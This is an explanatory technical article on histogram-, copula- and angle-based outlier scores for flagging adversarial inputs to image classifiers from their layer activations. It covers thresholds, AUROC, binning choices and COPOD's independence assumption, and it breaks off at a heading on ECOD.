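# Histogram, copula and angle-based outlier scores for detecting adversarial inputs from network activations

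## What does it mean to find an adversarial input as an outlier?

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. Most of the research concerns neural networks that classify images, and the standard example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a pattern to the photograph that was too faint for a person to see. It changed each pixel value by 0.007 on the network's input scale, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, had labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the pictures.

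Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) define the attacker's goal formally in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*. Given a classifier f and a normal input x, the attacker wants an input x′ such that ‖x′ − x‖ < ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x), where ε limits the size of the change.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a weighted sum, the basic operation of a neural network, to explain how a change that is negligible in every pixel can have a large effect inside the network. If the sum has n inputs and the weights have average magnitude m, an attacker who shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by ε·m·n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so with ε = 0.007 and an assumed m of 0.01, the sum changes by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and changes the sum by roughly ε·m·√n, or 0.03.

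An outlier detector compares what the network computes internally on a new input with what it computes on normal ones, and flags the new input if it is unusual enough. To do this, it uses an outlier score, a number that ranks inputs by how unusual they are. The histogram-based outlier score (HBOS) adds up how rare each value is in the histogram for its part of the network, over all the parts that the detector monitors. Copula-based outlier detection (COPOD) adds up how far each value lies in the tail of its distribution. Angle-based outlier detection (ABOD) treats an input's values together as one point, and considers that point an outlier if the other points lie in similar directions from it. None of these methods requires examples of attacks.

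### From an input to an alarm

A neural network consists of layers, and each layer consists of units. For a given input, each unit outputs one number, and the d numbers from one layer form that layer's activation vector.

Building a detector starts with choosing a layer. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) tested the same score at several depths of a DenseNet, an image classifier, trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that will alter the label, earlier layers often did better than the final one. Researchers can't tell in advance from the network which layer will work best, and if they pick the one that catches the most attacks, they have used knowledge of those attacks to build the detector.

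The next step is pooling. Layers of an image classifier usually output feature maps, with one grid of values per channel. A layer with 512 channels and a 4 by 4 grid outputs 8,192 numbers. Lee and colleagues average each grid, which reduces this output to a vector of 512 numbers, one per channel. Averaging reduces the computation in later steps, but if an attack raises a channel's value at one position and lowers it equally at another, the average does not change.

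The builder then runs n normal inputs through the network and stores their activation vectors as the reference set, which defines what counts as usual. *GraphRectify* (2026) points out that changing the network can alter both the length and the distribution of the vectors, so the builder needs a new reference set for each network. The detector can then use this set to compute an outlier score for any new input.

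A detector flags an input when its outlier score exceeds a threshold, which should be set using normal inputs held out from the reference set. Inputs in the reference set helped define what is usual, so they tend to score lower than new normal inputs, and a threshold set on them would produce too many false alarms. The simplest rule is to choose a tolerable false-alarm rate α and set the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the held-out scores. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes this rule with α = 0.02, so that 2% of the held-out normal images score above the threshold.

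*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa et al., 2025) uses a slightly stricter version. It sorts n held-out scores from low to high and sets the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 scores and α = 0.05, that is the 950th. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α on average over possible held-out sets, provided that future normal inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones, but the rate for any one held-out set can be slightly higher. In the paper's test, which used 5,000 images to set the threshold and another 5,000 to check it, the false-alarm rate was 5.58% for a target of 5%. When the normal images changed severely, the old threshold could flag far too many of them. Setting a new threshold from the changed images brought the rate back to between 4.50% and 5.36% in five such cases.

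### Clean references, contaminated data and labelled attacks

This procedure assumes a clean reference set. Much of the literature on outliers deals with a different task, in which the data under analysis already contain the outliers and no clean portion is available. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, a guide to the scikit-learn software library, uses "outlier detection" only for that task and calls the comparison with clean data "novelty detection". The same formula can often be used for both, but it behaves differently. Suppose an attacker sends 500 similar adversarial inputs. If they are part of the data that define normality, they form a cluster and make one another look ordinary. They can't affect a clean reference set, so the 500th stands out as much as the first.

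A detector can also be an ordinary classifier trained on inputs labelled "normal" or "adversarial". Aldahdooh and colleagues call this supervised detection, and they call detection that learns from normal data alone unsupervised. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) added an "outlier class" to a classifier, but they trained that class on adversarial inputs, so the detector is supervised despite its name.

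Lee and colleagues fit the score at each layer to normal data, but they combine the layers using weights learned from labelled attacks. Their results therefore do not show how well an outlier score works without any attacks to learn from.

### Measuring a detector

The usual measure of a detector's quality is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random normal one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that attacks tend to look more normal than normal inputs do. Lee and colleagues report an AUROC far below 0.5 for an older detector that combines a density estimate with the classifier's confidence. They trained it on labelled attacks and tested it on the basic iterative method, which alters an image in many small steps. On a DenseNet for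 CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.968 when training included that attack, but 0.031 when the training attacks came from the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step.

AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a detector in use has only one, so many papers also give the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, typically 5%. This is the share of attacks that score above a threshold that 5% of normal inputs exceed. The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same detector. When Lee and colleagues tried to tell photographs of house numbers (unfamiliar inputs, not attacks) from CIFAR-10 images, a score based on the classifier's confidence had an AUROC of 0.899 but detected only 32.5% of the house numbers at 5% false alarms. Another score reached 0.967 and detected 86.6%. The same paper's introduction mixes up the two measures, presenting 95.8% as a detection rate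 against one attack when the results table lists that figure as an AUROC.

Neither measure depends on how rare attacks are, but the share of alarms that are real does. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 90% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks and 99,900 are normal. The detector catches 90 of the attacks and raises 4,995 false alarms, so 90 of 5,085 alarms are real, or 1.8%. Catching all 100 attacks would raise that share to only 2.0%. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more. For half of the alarms to be real at 90% detection, the rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, and the rule of Yun and colleagues needs at least about 1,100 held-out normal inputs to set such a threshold. The attack rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and a service under sustained attack would face a higher one.

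### Scores for comparison

An AUROC is easier to interpret alongside the results of familiar methods on the same data, so four such methods serve as baselines for HBOS, COPOD and ABOD.

- **Nearest-neighbour distance** is the distance from the new activation vector to its k-th closest vector in the reference set, or the average distance to the k closest.
- **The local outlier factor** compares how densely reference vectors lie around the new vector with how densely they lie around its neighbours. A value near 1 is normal, and a value well above 1 marks a point in a sparser spot than its neighbours occupy.
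- **An isolation forest** cuts the data again and again at random values of randomly chosen units. A point that ends up alone after few cuts is an outlier.
- **Mahalanobis distance** is the distance from the mean in units that account for each direction's variance and correlation. Its square is (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) for an activation vector a, mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Lee and colleagues use a separate mean for each class, with one shared covariance matrix, and take the squared distance to the nearest class.

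### The hypothesis and its weak points

These scores assume that an adversarial input resembles a normal one in its pixels but not in its activations. Grosse and colleagues argued for a related claim, that adversarial inputs follow a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. This argument is not conclusive, since classifiers also mislabel some ordinary inputs. Two distributions can also differ without the difference being visible in any single input. Their statistical test, which compared raw inputs rather than activations, often needed a batch of about 50 inputs to tell the two distributions apart.

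*RangeAD* (Hinkamp et al., 2026) gives a more direct reason to expect unusual activations. It argues that a network's weights and training data together confine each unit to a certain range on normal inputs, so a value outside that range is a sign of an anomaly. But an attack might keep every unit within its range and still move hundreds of them slightly, into a combination that normal inputs never produce.

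Yun and colleagues provide the best measurements of how attacks change activations. They paired each clean image with a changed version, measured the distance between the two images' activations at every layer, and calculated the factor by which this distance grew from one layer to the next. They used cropping, flipping and random noise to set an upper bound on the growth caused by harmless changes. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, growth exceeded this bound at some layer for 87.51% of the attacked images and 3.57% of the harmlessly changed ones.

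That is strong evidence that attacks disturb activations, but a detector in use has only the altered input and the reference set, with no clean original to compare against. An attack can move an activation vector far from where it started and still leave it among normal vectors. If the altered panda's activations ended up where those of real gibbons lie, no outlier score could separate the two. This is a real danger near the output, because the last layers determine the label, and a confident "gibbon" label requires activations that resemble a gibbon's at least in the respects that affect the label. *Learning to Verify* (2026) similarly notes that detectors that rely on low confidence may miss attacks that the classifier mislabels with high confidence. Such attacks are common. In one experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits, a network mislabelled 89.4% of the adversarial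 inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Detection results are mixed. On CIFAR-10, Yun and colleagues found that two nearest-neighbour detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.55 in AUROC, barely above chance, against projected gradient descent (a many-step attack from a random starting point) and AutoAttack (a standard battery of strong attacks). These detectors were baselines in a paper that proposes a rival method, so they may not have been tuned as carefully as possible. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports 0.982 and 0.972 against the same two attacks, also with a nearest-neighbour score on CIFAR-10, but it uses a different network and replaces plain activations with attribution data, which trace an output back to what produced it. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but they suggest that the choice of what to record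 matters at least as much as the choice of score.

The hypothesis can also fail when a normal input has unusual activations. Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning*, separate intentional anomalies, meaning attacks, from unintentional ones, such as a kind of object absent from the training data. Both raise an outlier score, so an alarm alone does not prove an attack. Bulusu and colleagues also warn that adversarial inputs tend to "disguise themselves as normal data". An attacker who knows about the detector can deliberately try to make inputs look normal to it.

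## How does the histogram-based score work?

HBOS scores every unit separately and adds up the results. Goldstein and Dengel (2012) proposed it in *Histogram-based Outlier Score (HBOS)* as a fast method for large datasets. They scored the same data they had used to build the histograms. A detector of adversarial inputs instead scores new inputs, which can fall into empty bins, and the original formula does not handle that case.

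### The formula

For each unit, the builder divides the range of values into k bins and counts the reference inputs in each bin. The height of a bin is the share of reference inputs it contains, divided by its width, which makes it an estimate of the probability density. The builder then divides all heights in a histogram by the tallest, so that the tallest bin has height 1. If hⱼ(aⱼ) is the scaled height of the bin that contains the value of unit j, the score of an activation vector a is

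HBOS(a) = ln(1/h₁(a₁)) + ln(1/h₂(a₂)) + … + ln(1/h_d(a_d)).

Suppose there are 100 reference inputs and two units, and each unit's values fall into five equally wide bins with counts of 5, 20, 50, 20 and 5. The scaled heights are 0.1, 0.4, 1, 0.4 and 0.1, so the bins contribute 2.30 (ln 10), 0.92, 0, 0.92 and 2.30 to the score. An input in the middle bin of one unit and an outer bin of the other scores 2.30, and an input in an outer bin of both scores 4.61. An input in the second bin of both units scores 1.83, less than the input with one rare value. With a third such unit, three mildly unusual values would score 2.75, more than one rare value and two typical ones. Small deviations can therefore add up to a high score, but normal inputs accumulate them too, which becomes a problem when there are many units.

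The score has a simple interpretation if the units are independent. The density of the whole vector is then the product of the densities of its values, p(a) = p₁(a₁) · … · p_d(a_d), and the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum. Each scaled height is pⱼ(aⱼ)/Mⱼ, where Mⱼ is the tallest density in the histogram of unit j. It follows that

HBOS(a) = −ln p(a) + (ln M₁ + … + ln M_d).

The part in brackets is the same for every input, so HBOS is a negative log-likelihood up to a constant. In the example, with bins of width 1, an input that falls in a middle bin for one feature and an outer bin for the other has density 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. Its negative logarithm is 3.69, and adding the constant, 2 ln 0.5 = −1.39, gives 2.30 as before. Goldstein and Dengel compare the score to naive Bayes, a classifier that also multiplies one probability per feature as if the features were independent.

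The same derivation shows that scaling the heights does not affect the ranking of inputs, because dividing a histogram by its tallest bin adds the same number to that unit's contribution for every input. Goldstein and Dengel write that the scaling gives each feature equal weight, but a unit whose bins differ greatly in height still influences the ranking more than a unit with a flat histogram. The scaling does provide a natural zero, since the most common value of any unit contributes nothing.

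The logarithm also keeps the score within the range of a computer's standard number format. A product of 2,048 densities of 0.5 each is about 10⁻⁶¹⁷, which is too small for that format, but the sum of their logarithms fits.

### Choosing the bins

Goldstein and Dengel describe two kinds of bins. Fixed-width bins divide the range of a unit's values into k equal intervals. Equal-count bins, which they call dynamic, each contain n/k neighbouring values out of the n sorted values, so bins are wider and lower where values are sparse. They recommend equal-count bins when the distribution is unknown or has a long tail, because a few extreme values can stretch the range so far that most of the data fall into a few fixed-width bins.

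Equal-count bins solve this problem only partly. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 reference values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the last is 100. Ten fixed-width bins are each 10 wide, so a new value of 8 falls in the same bin as all the ordinary values and contributes nothing to the score. With ten equal-count bins, nine are about 0.1 wide and the tenth runs from 0.9 to 100, so the new value contributes about 6.9. But every ordinary value above 0.9 also contributes 6.9, which affects about a tenth of normal inputs. Using 32 bins would reduce this share to about 3%.

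Repeated values further complicate equal-count bins. *Application of Histogram-Based Outlier Scores to Detect Computer Network Anomalies* (Paulauskas and Baskys, 2019) gives the example of eight ones, two twos and two nines. Requesting four bins produces only three, because equal values must stay together. The bin that contains only ones has zero width, so its height is undefined. Goldstein and Dengel give no rule for this case, which matters for units that often output exactly zero.

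Using too few bins puts rare and common values in the same bin, while using too many makes the counts noisy. For example, if 100 inputs are spread over 50 bins, one bin may contain one input and its neighbour two by chance, and their contributions to the score then differ by ln 2 ≈ 0.69. A common rule of thumb sets k to the square root of n, which gives 100 bins for 10,000 reference inputs.

The evidence on how much this choice matters is mixed. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Multivariate Data*, Goldstein and Uchida (2016) ran HBOS on ten datasets, varying the number of equal-count bins between 10 and 50. The standard deviation of the AUROC was at most 0.025 on any dataset, which suggests that the number hardly matters within that range. However, one of the ten was a set of 809 handwritten digits that also appears in the 2012 paper, where HBOS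 had an AUROC of 0.921 with the best settings, compared with an average of 0.748 in the 2016 paper. The implementations may differ in other ways too, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about results obtained with the best settings, because finding those settings takes labelled anomalies, which an unsupervised detector does not have.

The experiment by Paulauskas and Baskys is closer to how a detector would be used, because it scored 22,544 new network connections against a clean reference set of 67,343 normal ones. They measured performance with the F-measure, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacks detected. At the best threshold, it was 0.86 with fixed-width bins, whatever their number, and 0.87 with equal-count bins. More bins made the exact threshold less important. The F-measure stayed above 0.8 over a range of 23 points on the score with 25 fixed-width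 bins, and over 29 points with 259 or more. However, binning can have little effect on this dataset, because 36 of its 41 features have so few distinct values that each value gets its own bin when k is 259. Activations usually take many more distinct values, so binning could affect them more.

### Empty bins and values outside the range

When HBOS scores the data it was built from, every value falls in a non-empty bin. A new input can have a value that falls in an empty bin or outside the histogram's range. The height is then zero and ln(1/0) is infinite, so a single unit would determine the whole score. Any detector that scores new inputs needs a rule for these cases, and the rules in use differ considerably.

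Paulauskas and Baskys add the new input to the reference data before they score it, so its bin always has a count of at least one. With fixed-width bins, an extreme new value can also stretch the range and push the ordinary values into fewer bins.

*Improved histogram-based anomaly detector with the extended principal component features* (Aryal, Agrahari Baniya and Santosh, 2019) uses a close relative of HBOS called SPAD, which adds one to every count. The estimated probability of a bin with c reference inputs is (c + 1)/(n + k). An empty bin then contributes ln(n + k), which grows with the reference set. This is sensible because a bin that stays empty after 10,000 inputs is stronger evidence of rarity than one that stays empty after 100. SPAD also spaces its bins over three standard deviations on either side of the mean, so that a few extreme values do not determine the bin width.

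PyOD, a Python library for outlier detection, by contrast uses ten fixed-width bins by default and adds 0.1 to each density before taking the base-2 logarithm (Zhao, *Source code for pyod.models.hbos*). An empty bin therefore contributes −log₂ 0.1 ≈ 3.32, however large the reference set is. The table compares the contributions for the five-bin example, assuming bins of width 1, and adds a row for an empty bin.

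| Reference inputs in the bin | Goldstein and Dengel | Aryal and colleagues | Zhao (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 1.61 | 1.74 |
| 5 | 2.30 | 2.86 | 2.74 |
| 0 | infinite | 4.65 | 3.32 |

PyOD also limits the contribution of values outside the range. A value up to half a bin width beyond the edge gets the score of the edge bin, and any value farther out gets the score of the rarest bin. In the five-bin example no bin is empty, so an activation a thousand times larger than any in the reference set contributes 2.74, the same as an ordinary value in an outer bin, which a tenth of the reference inputs have. If attacks push units out of their normal range, as Hinkamp and colleagues expect of anomalies, this rule discards much of the evidence.

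The added 0.1 also makes a unit's influence on the score depend on the scale of its activations, because PyOD does not scale the bin heights to a maximum of 1. With bins of width 1, an outer bin contributes 2.00 more than the middle bin. If the same unit's values were a hundred times larger, all densities would be a hundred times smaller. The constant would then be much larger than the densities, and the difference would shrink to 0.06. A unit with large activations would therefore have little effect on the score. PiML, a toolbox that wraps PyOD's version of HBOS, has an option to standardize the data first and switches it on by default. Anyone who uses PyOD directly on activations should also standardize them, using each unit's mean and standard deviation from the reference set.

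### Cost and practical appeal

The time needed to build the histograms is proportional to the number of units d. It is also proportional to n for fixed-width bins, and to n log n for equal-count bins, because the values have to be sorted. Scoring a new input takes one lookup per unit, regardless of the size of the reference set. The histograms also use little memory. With ten bins for each of 2,048 units, they require 20,480 heights plus the bin edges, whereas a nearest-neighbour method that stores 10,000 reference vectors keeps about 20 million numbers.

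HBOS ran much faster than distance-based methods in two published comparisons. On a dataset with a million records and 15 features, Goldstein and Dengel measured 38 seconds for HBOS with fixed-width bins, 46 seconds with equal-count bins, and 23 hours and 46 minutes for the local outlier factor. On about 620,000 records of network traffic, Goldstein and Uchida measured less than 4 seconds for HBOS and 538 minutes for nearest-neighbour distance. In both comparisons, the distance methods compared each of the n records with all the others, so their work grew with n². A detector compares each new input only with a reference set, which takes n distances for a set of n records, so the gap per input is smaller than these times suggest.

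*DOC-NAD* (2022), a system for detecting attacks on computer networks, also uses HBOS for its speed. It extracts features with a deep network and then scores them with HBOS, which is similar to scoring activations.

HBOS also avoids computing distances, so users don't have to choose a number of neighbours. A unit with large values can dominate an ordinary distance, but in the original HBOS formula, multiplying a unit's values by a constant doesn't change the score. The score also detects rare values in the middle of a distribution. If a unit is normally near 0 or near 10, a value of 5 falls in a sparse bin and scores high, even though it is close to the mean.

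Each term of the sum can also serve as an anomaly score for its own feature, as *EM-AUC*, a paper on evaluating network intrusion detectors, points out. An analyst can therefore sort the units by their contributions to see which ones caused an alarm, although this does not explain what those units represent.

### Adding pairs of units

HBOS ignores dependence between features, so it can miss an input whose values are all common separately but never occur together, as the next section shows with a correlated pair. Goldstein and Uchida suggest that ignoring dependence does less harm in high dimensions because the data are sparser, but they do not test this directly. On their only dataset with hundreds of features, 400 measurements of recorded speech, HBOS had an AUROC of 0.471, slightly worse than chance, and most of the other methods were also close to 0.5.

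*Extended Histogram-based Outlier Score (EHBOS)* (Islam, 2025) demonstrates the weakness with two synthetic datasets. The first has two separate clusters and two outliers that are far from both, although each of their coordinates is typical on its own. In the second, the normal points lie close to a straight line, and two outliers lie away from the line but within the usual range of both features. HBOS scores the outliers in both datasets as low as normal points.

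EHBOS adds a two-dimensional histogram for every pair of features. It divides each histogram into rectangular cells and estimates a cell's density as its share of the data divided by its area. A point's pair score is the sum, over all pairs, of the negative logarithm of the density of the cell containing it. EHBOS normalizes this score and the ordinary HBOS score, then averages them. In the two synthetic datasets, the pair score alone clearly separates the outliers from the normal points.

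The results on real data are much less convincing. Islam compared the two methods on 17 benchmark datasets, and EHBOS had the higher AUROC on ten, the lower on six and the same on one. The AUROC rose from 0.700 with HBOS to 0.852 with EHBOS on a dataset of glass samples, and from 0.851 to 0.904 on one of heart measurements. But it fell from 0.828 to 0.627 on one set of handwritten digits, from 0.614 to 0.465 on another, and from 1.000 to 0.856 on a medical dataset with 148 records. Islam describes the losses as slight, which is not true of these three. The extension brings no overall gain, since the average AUROC over all 17 datasets is 0.785 for HBOS and 0.779 for EHBOS.

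Having too few records may explain some of the losses. If each feature has ten bins, a pair of features has 100 cells, and 148 records average only 1.5 per cell. Many cells are then nearly empty by chance, and normal records that fall into them look rare.

The number of pairs is a serious obstacle for activations. A layer with d units has d(d − 1)/2 pairs, which is 130,816 for 512 units and 2,096,128 for 2,048 units. With ten bins per unit, the larger layer needs about 210 million cells, and every new input requires more than two million lookups instead of 2,048. The dataset with the most features in Islam's comparison had 274 features, or 37,401 pairs, and its AUROC rose by only 0.005.

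Aryal and colleagues account for dependence with less computation. They compute the principal components, which are weighted sums of the features that are uncorrelated on the reference data, and add one histogram per component. This doubles the number of histograms, so 2,048 units need 4,096. A point off the line in Islam's second example would have an unusual value on the component that runs across the line. They tested this version on 15 datasets, using half of the normal data as a clean reference set. It beat their basic histogram score on 13 of them, and the average AUROC rose from 0.800 to 0.866, but on a thyroid dataset the AUROC fell from 0.870 to 0.788. Computing the components takes time that grows with d³, but the builder does this only when setting up the detector. The components capture only linear relations, so an attack that breaks a nonlinear dependence between units could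 still go undetected.

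## How does the copula-based score work, and does it use the copula?

COPOD is named after the copula, a function that describes how the values of different units depend on one another, but its final score contains no term for this dependence. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *COPOD*, start from copula theory but treat the units as independent partway through the derivation. The resulting score ignores dependence and adds up one number per unit, as HBOS does.

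### Sklar's theorem

Sklar's theorem splits a joint distribution into the marginal distributions of the units and a copula that joins them. Let Fⱼ(a) be the share of normal inputs for which unit j outputs a or less. This function turns a value into a rank between 0 and 1. The median has rank 0.5, and a value that only 1% of normal inputs exceed has rank 0.99. The theorem, as Pearson, Zanello and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Anomaly Detection via Differentiable D-vine Copulas*, state it, is that every joint distribution F with continuous marginal distributions has exactly one copula C for which

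F(a₁, …, a_d) = C(F₁(a₁), …, F_d(a_d)).

The left side is the probability that every unit outputs at most its given value. The right side computes the same probability from the ranks alone, so C must contain everything about the joint distribution that the marginal distributions leave out.

Suppose two units are both at their median, so both ranks are 0.5. If the units are independent, the probability that both are at or below the median is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If they always rise and fall together, the probability is 0.5, and if one always rises when the other falls, it is 0. For two normally distributed units with a correlation of 0.95, it is about 0.45. The marginal distributions can be identical in all four cases, with only the copula differing. The copula of independent units is the product of the ranks, C(u₁, …, u_d) = u₁ · … · u_d.

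### COPOD's algorithm

For each unit, COPOD computes the fraction of reference inputs whose value is at most that of the new input (the left-tail share) and the fraction whose value is at least as large (the right-tail share). It then takes the negative logarithm of each share, which turns a small share into a large number. For example, a right-tail share of 0.01 becomes 4.61.

COPOD also computes the skewness of each unit, which is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. It is negative if the distribution has a long left tail and positive if it has a long right tail. The algorithm then forms three sums over all units:

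- the left sum, which uses the left-tail share of every unit
- the right sum, which uses the right-tail share of every unit
- the skewness-corrected sum, which uses the left tail for units with negative skewness and the right tail for all others

The outlier score is the largest of the three. In the following example, the new input has a high value in unit 1, a low value in unit 2 and an ordinary value in unit 3.

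| Unit | Skewness | Left-tail share | Right-tail share | Left term | Right term | Term chosen by skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| 2 | negative | 0.04 | 0.96 | 3.22 | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| 3 | positive | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sum | | | | 3.75 | 4.87 | 8.05 |

The score is 8.05. If units 1 and 2 had the opposite skewness, the third sum would be 0.98 and the score would fall to 4.87, even though the input is equally far out in both tails.

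Li and colleagues justify the skewness rule with a two-dimensional example in which all outliers lie to the lower left of the normal points. Only the left sum finds them, and the rule picks the left tail because both features have negative skewness. *ECOD* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up paper, describes the same example as 180 normal points from a Gaussian distribution and 20 outliers spread evenly over a square. A Gaussian distribution is symmetric, so the skewness must come at least partly from the outliers. A clean reference set contains no outliers, so its skewness reflects only the shape of the normal activations, which need not indicate the direction in which an attack will push a unit.

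COPOD has no bins or other settings to choose. Because it uses only ranks, multiplying a unit's values by a positive constant does not change the score, so the data need no standardization. Each unit's term also shows how much that unit contributes to the score. In a dataset of breast cell samples with nine features, Li and colleagues trace one malignant sample's high score to three features, including the uniformity of cell size.

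### Where the copula drops out

The empirical copula estimates C directly from the reference set. For a new input, it is the share of reference inputs that are at or below the new input in every unit at once. Li and colleagues write this share as an average over the reference inputs. Each reference input enters the average as a product of d factors, one per unit, and a factor is 1 if the reference value is low enough and 0 if it isn't. Up to this point the dependence is intact. The next step replaces the average of the products with the product of the averages:

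P(U₁ ≤ u₁, …, U_d ≤ u_d) ≈ P(U₁ ≤ u₁) · … · P(U_d ≤ u_d) = u₁ · … · u_d.

Here U₁, …, U_d are the ranks of a random normal input. The negative logarithm of the last expression is COPOD's left sum. The two sides are equal for all ranks only if the units are independent, a condition that the 2020 paper does not state at this step. COPOD therefore uses the copula of independent units for every dataset, even if the data have a different copula. The only part of copula theory it keeps is the conversion of values into ranks.

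The paper presents the logarithm as a way to handle probabilities that shrink towards zero as the number of units grows. The logarithm solves this numerical problem, as it does for HBOS, but the empirical copula also has too little data to estimate such small probabilities. With 20 independent units and 10,000 reference inputs, a new input at the median of every unit has an expected 10,000 × 0.5²⁰, or about 0.01, reference inputs at or below it in all 20 units. The estimate is therefore almost always zero, and its logarithm is undefined. Multiplying the marginal probabilities avoids this problem but discards the dependence between units.

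### Two correlated units

An example with two units shows the drawback of this step. Each unit follows a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.95. In the inputs (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5), each value is unremarkable on its own, since 6.7% of normal inputs lie at least as far out on the same side. But the units nearly always rise and fall together, so the first input is ordinary and the second is extremely unusual, with Mahalanobis distances of about 1.5 and 9.5 respectively.

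COPOD ranks them in the opposite order, scoring the ordinary input (1.5, 1.5) as more unusual than the outlier (1.5, −1.5). A value of 1.5 has a left-tail share of 0.933 and a right-tail share of 0.067, whose negative logs are 0.07 and 2.71. For −1.5, the two are reversed. The ordinary input therefore has a right sum of 5.41, while the outlier's left and right sums each combine one large and one small term and reach only 2.78. About half of all normal inputs have a left or right sum larger than 2.78.

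The skewness-corrected sum can at best tie the outlier with the ordinary input. A normal distribution has no skewness, so in a finite reference set the sign of the sample skewness depends on chance. If the first unit happens to have positive skewness and the second negative, the outlier's corrected sum uses its two large terms and reaches 5.41, the same as the ordinary input's score. This is unlikely, because strongly correlated units tend to have sample skewness of the same sign. With a correlation of 0.95 and a large reference set, this combination of signs occurs about 9% of the time. When it does, the mirror image of the outlier, (−1.5, 1.5), still scores 2.78.

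Keeping the copula would not by itself have fixed the ranking. The true probability that both units are at least 1.5 is about 0.051, eleven times the product that COPOD uses, so the ordinary input's right tail would contribute 2.98 instead of 5.41. The outlier would still score slightly lower, at 2.71. Its rarity shows only in a mixed tail, where the first unit is at least 1.5 and the second is at most −1.5. The probability of that tail is below 10⁻²⁰, but neither the all-left nor the all-right tail isolates this combination.

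HBOS can't separate the two inputs either. The normal density is the same at 1.5 and −1.5, so each value contributes about 1.12 and both inputs score 2.25, apart from noise in the bin counts. No score that adds up separate terms for the units can use the correlation, because each term depends on only one unit's value.

### Values between two modes

COPOD also misses some inputs that HBOS can catch, such as a value of 5 in the earlier example of a unit that is normally near 0 or near 10. If the two groups are equally large, half of the reference inputs lie on each side of 5, so both tail shares are 0.5 and COPOD adds only 0.69 to the score.

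An input in the gap scores about 0.69 per unit, which is less than the average for normal inputs. The rank of a normal input is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the negative natural logarithm of such a number averages 1. With 100 independent units of this kind, the left and right sums therefore each average 100 for normal inputs, with a standard deviation of 10. An input that lies in the gap in all 100 units scores 69, so COPOD would treat it as less of an outlier than nearly every normal input.

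Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the 2022 paper, where they link rare events to the tails provided that the distribution has a single peak. They also report that their method does worse on two datasets, Ionosphere and Speech, and attribute this to outliers that mix with normal points instead of lying in a tail. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of each dataset, which can't show whether a point lies in the tail of any one of Speech's 400 features. The results don't favour HBOS on these datasets either. In the 2020 experiments, it had an AUROC of 0.561 on Ionosphere, while COPOD reached 0.831 and ABOD 0.925.

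### The 2020 experiments

Li and colleagues tested COPOD on 30 public datasets, training on 60% of the records, testing on the other 40%, and averaging the results of ten trials. They first compared four versions of the score. The skewness-corrected version had an average AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.782 for the average of both tails, 0.715 for the right tail alone and 0.506 for the left tail alone. These results seem to strongly support the skewness rule, but the advantage could be smaller with a clean reference set. The paper does not mention removing outliers from the training data, so they probably influenced the skewness.

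COPOD also had the highest average AUROC in a comparison with nine other detectors, and it ranked first on 12 of the 30 datasets.

| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| COPOD | 0.825 |
| Isolation forest | 0.809 |
| HBOS | 0.797 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.783 |
| Clustering-based local outlier factor | 0.762 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.760 |
| LODA (random projections with histograms) | 0.714 |
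| Local outlier factor | 0.697 |
| ABOD | 0.690 |
| Feature bagging | 0.679 |

COPOD's lead over HBOS depends heavily on one source of data. Two of the 30 datasets are versions of Ionosphere, and COPOD beats HBOS by 0.27 on each. These two results account for about two thirds of the total difference. Without them, the averages are 0.825 for COPOD and 0.815 for HBOS. Six other datasets appear in two versions, so the benchmark contains fewer than 30 independent tests.

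Most of the datasets have far fewer features than a network layer has units. Only four have more than 100: two versions of a heart dataset with 274 and 259 features, Speech with 400, and a set of internet advertisements with 1,555. On these four, COPOD and HBOS both average 0.681, and ABOD averages 0.694. Four datasets are too few to rank the methods, but these results give no evidence that COPOD's lead extends to data with more features.

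COPOD was also fast, taking 0.227 seconds per dataset on average, compared with 0.046 for HBOS. On random data with 10,000 records and 1,000 features, it took 5.2 seconds on a laptop. With a million records and 10,000 features, it took about 90 minutes.

### ECOD

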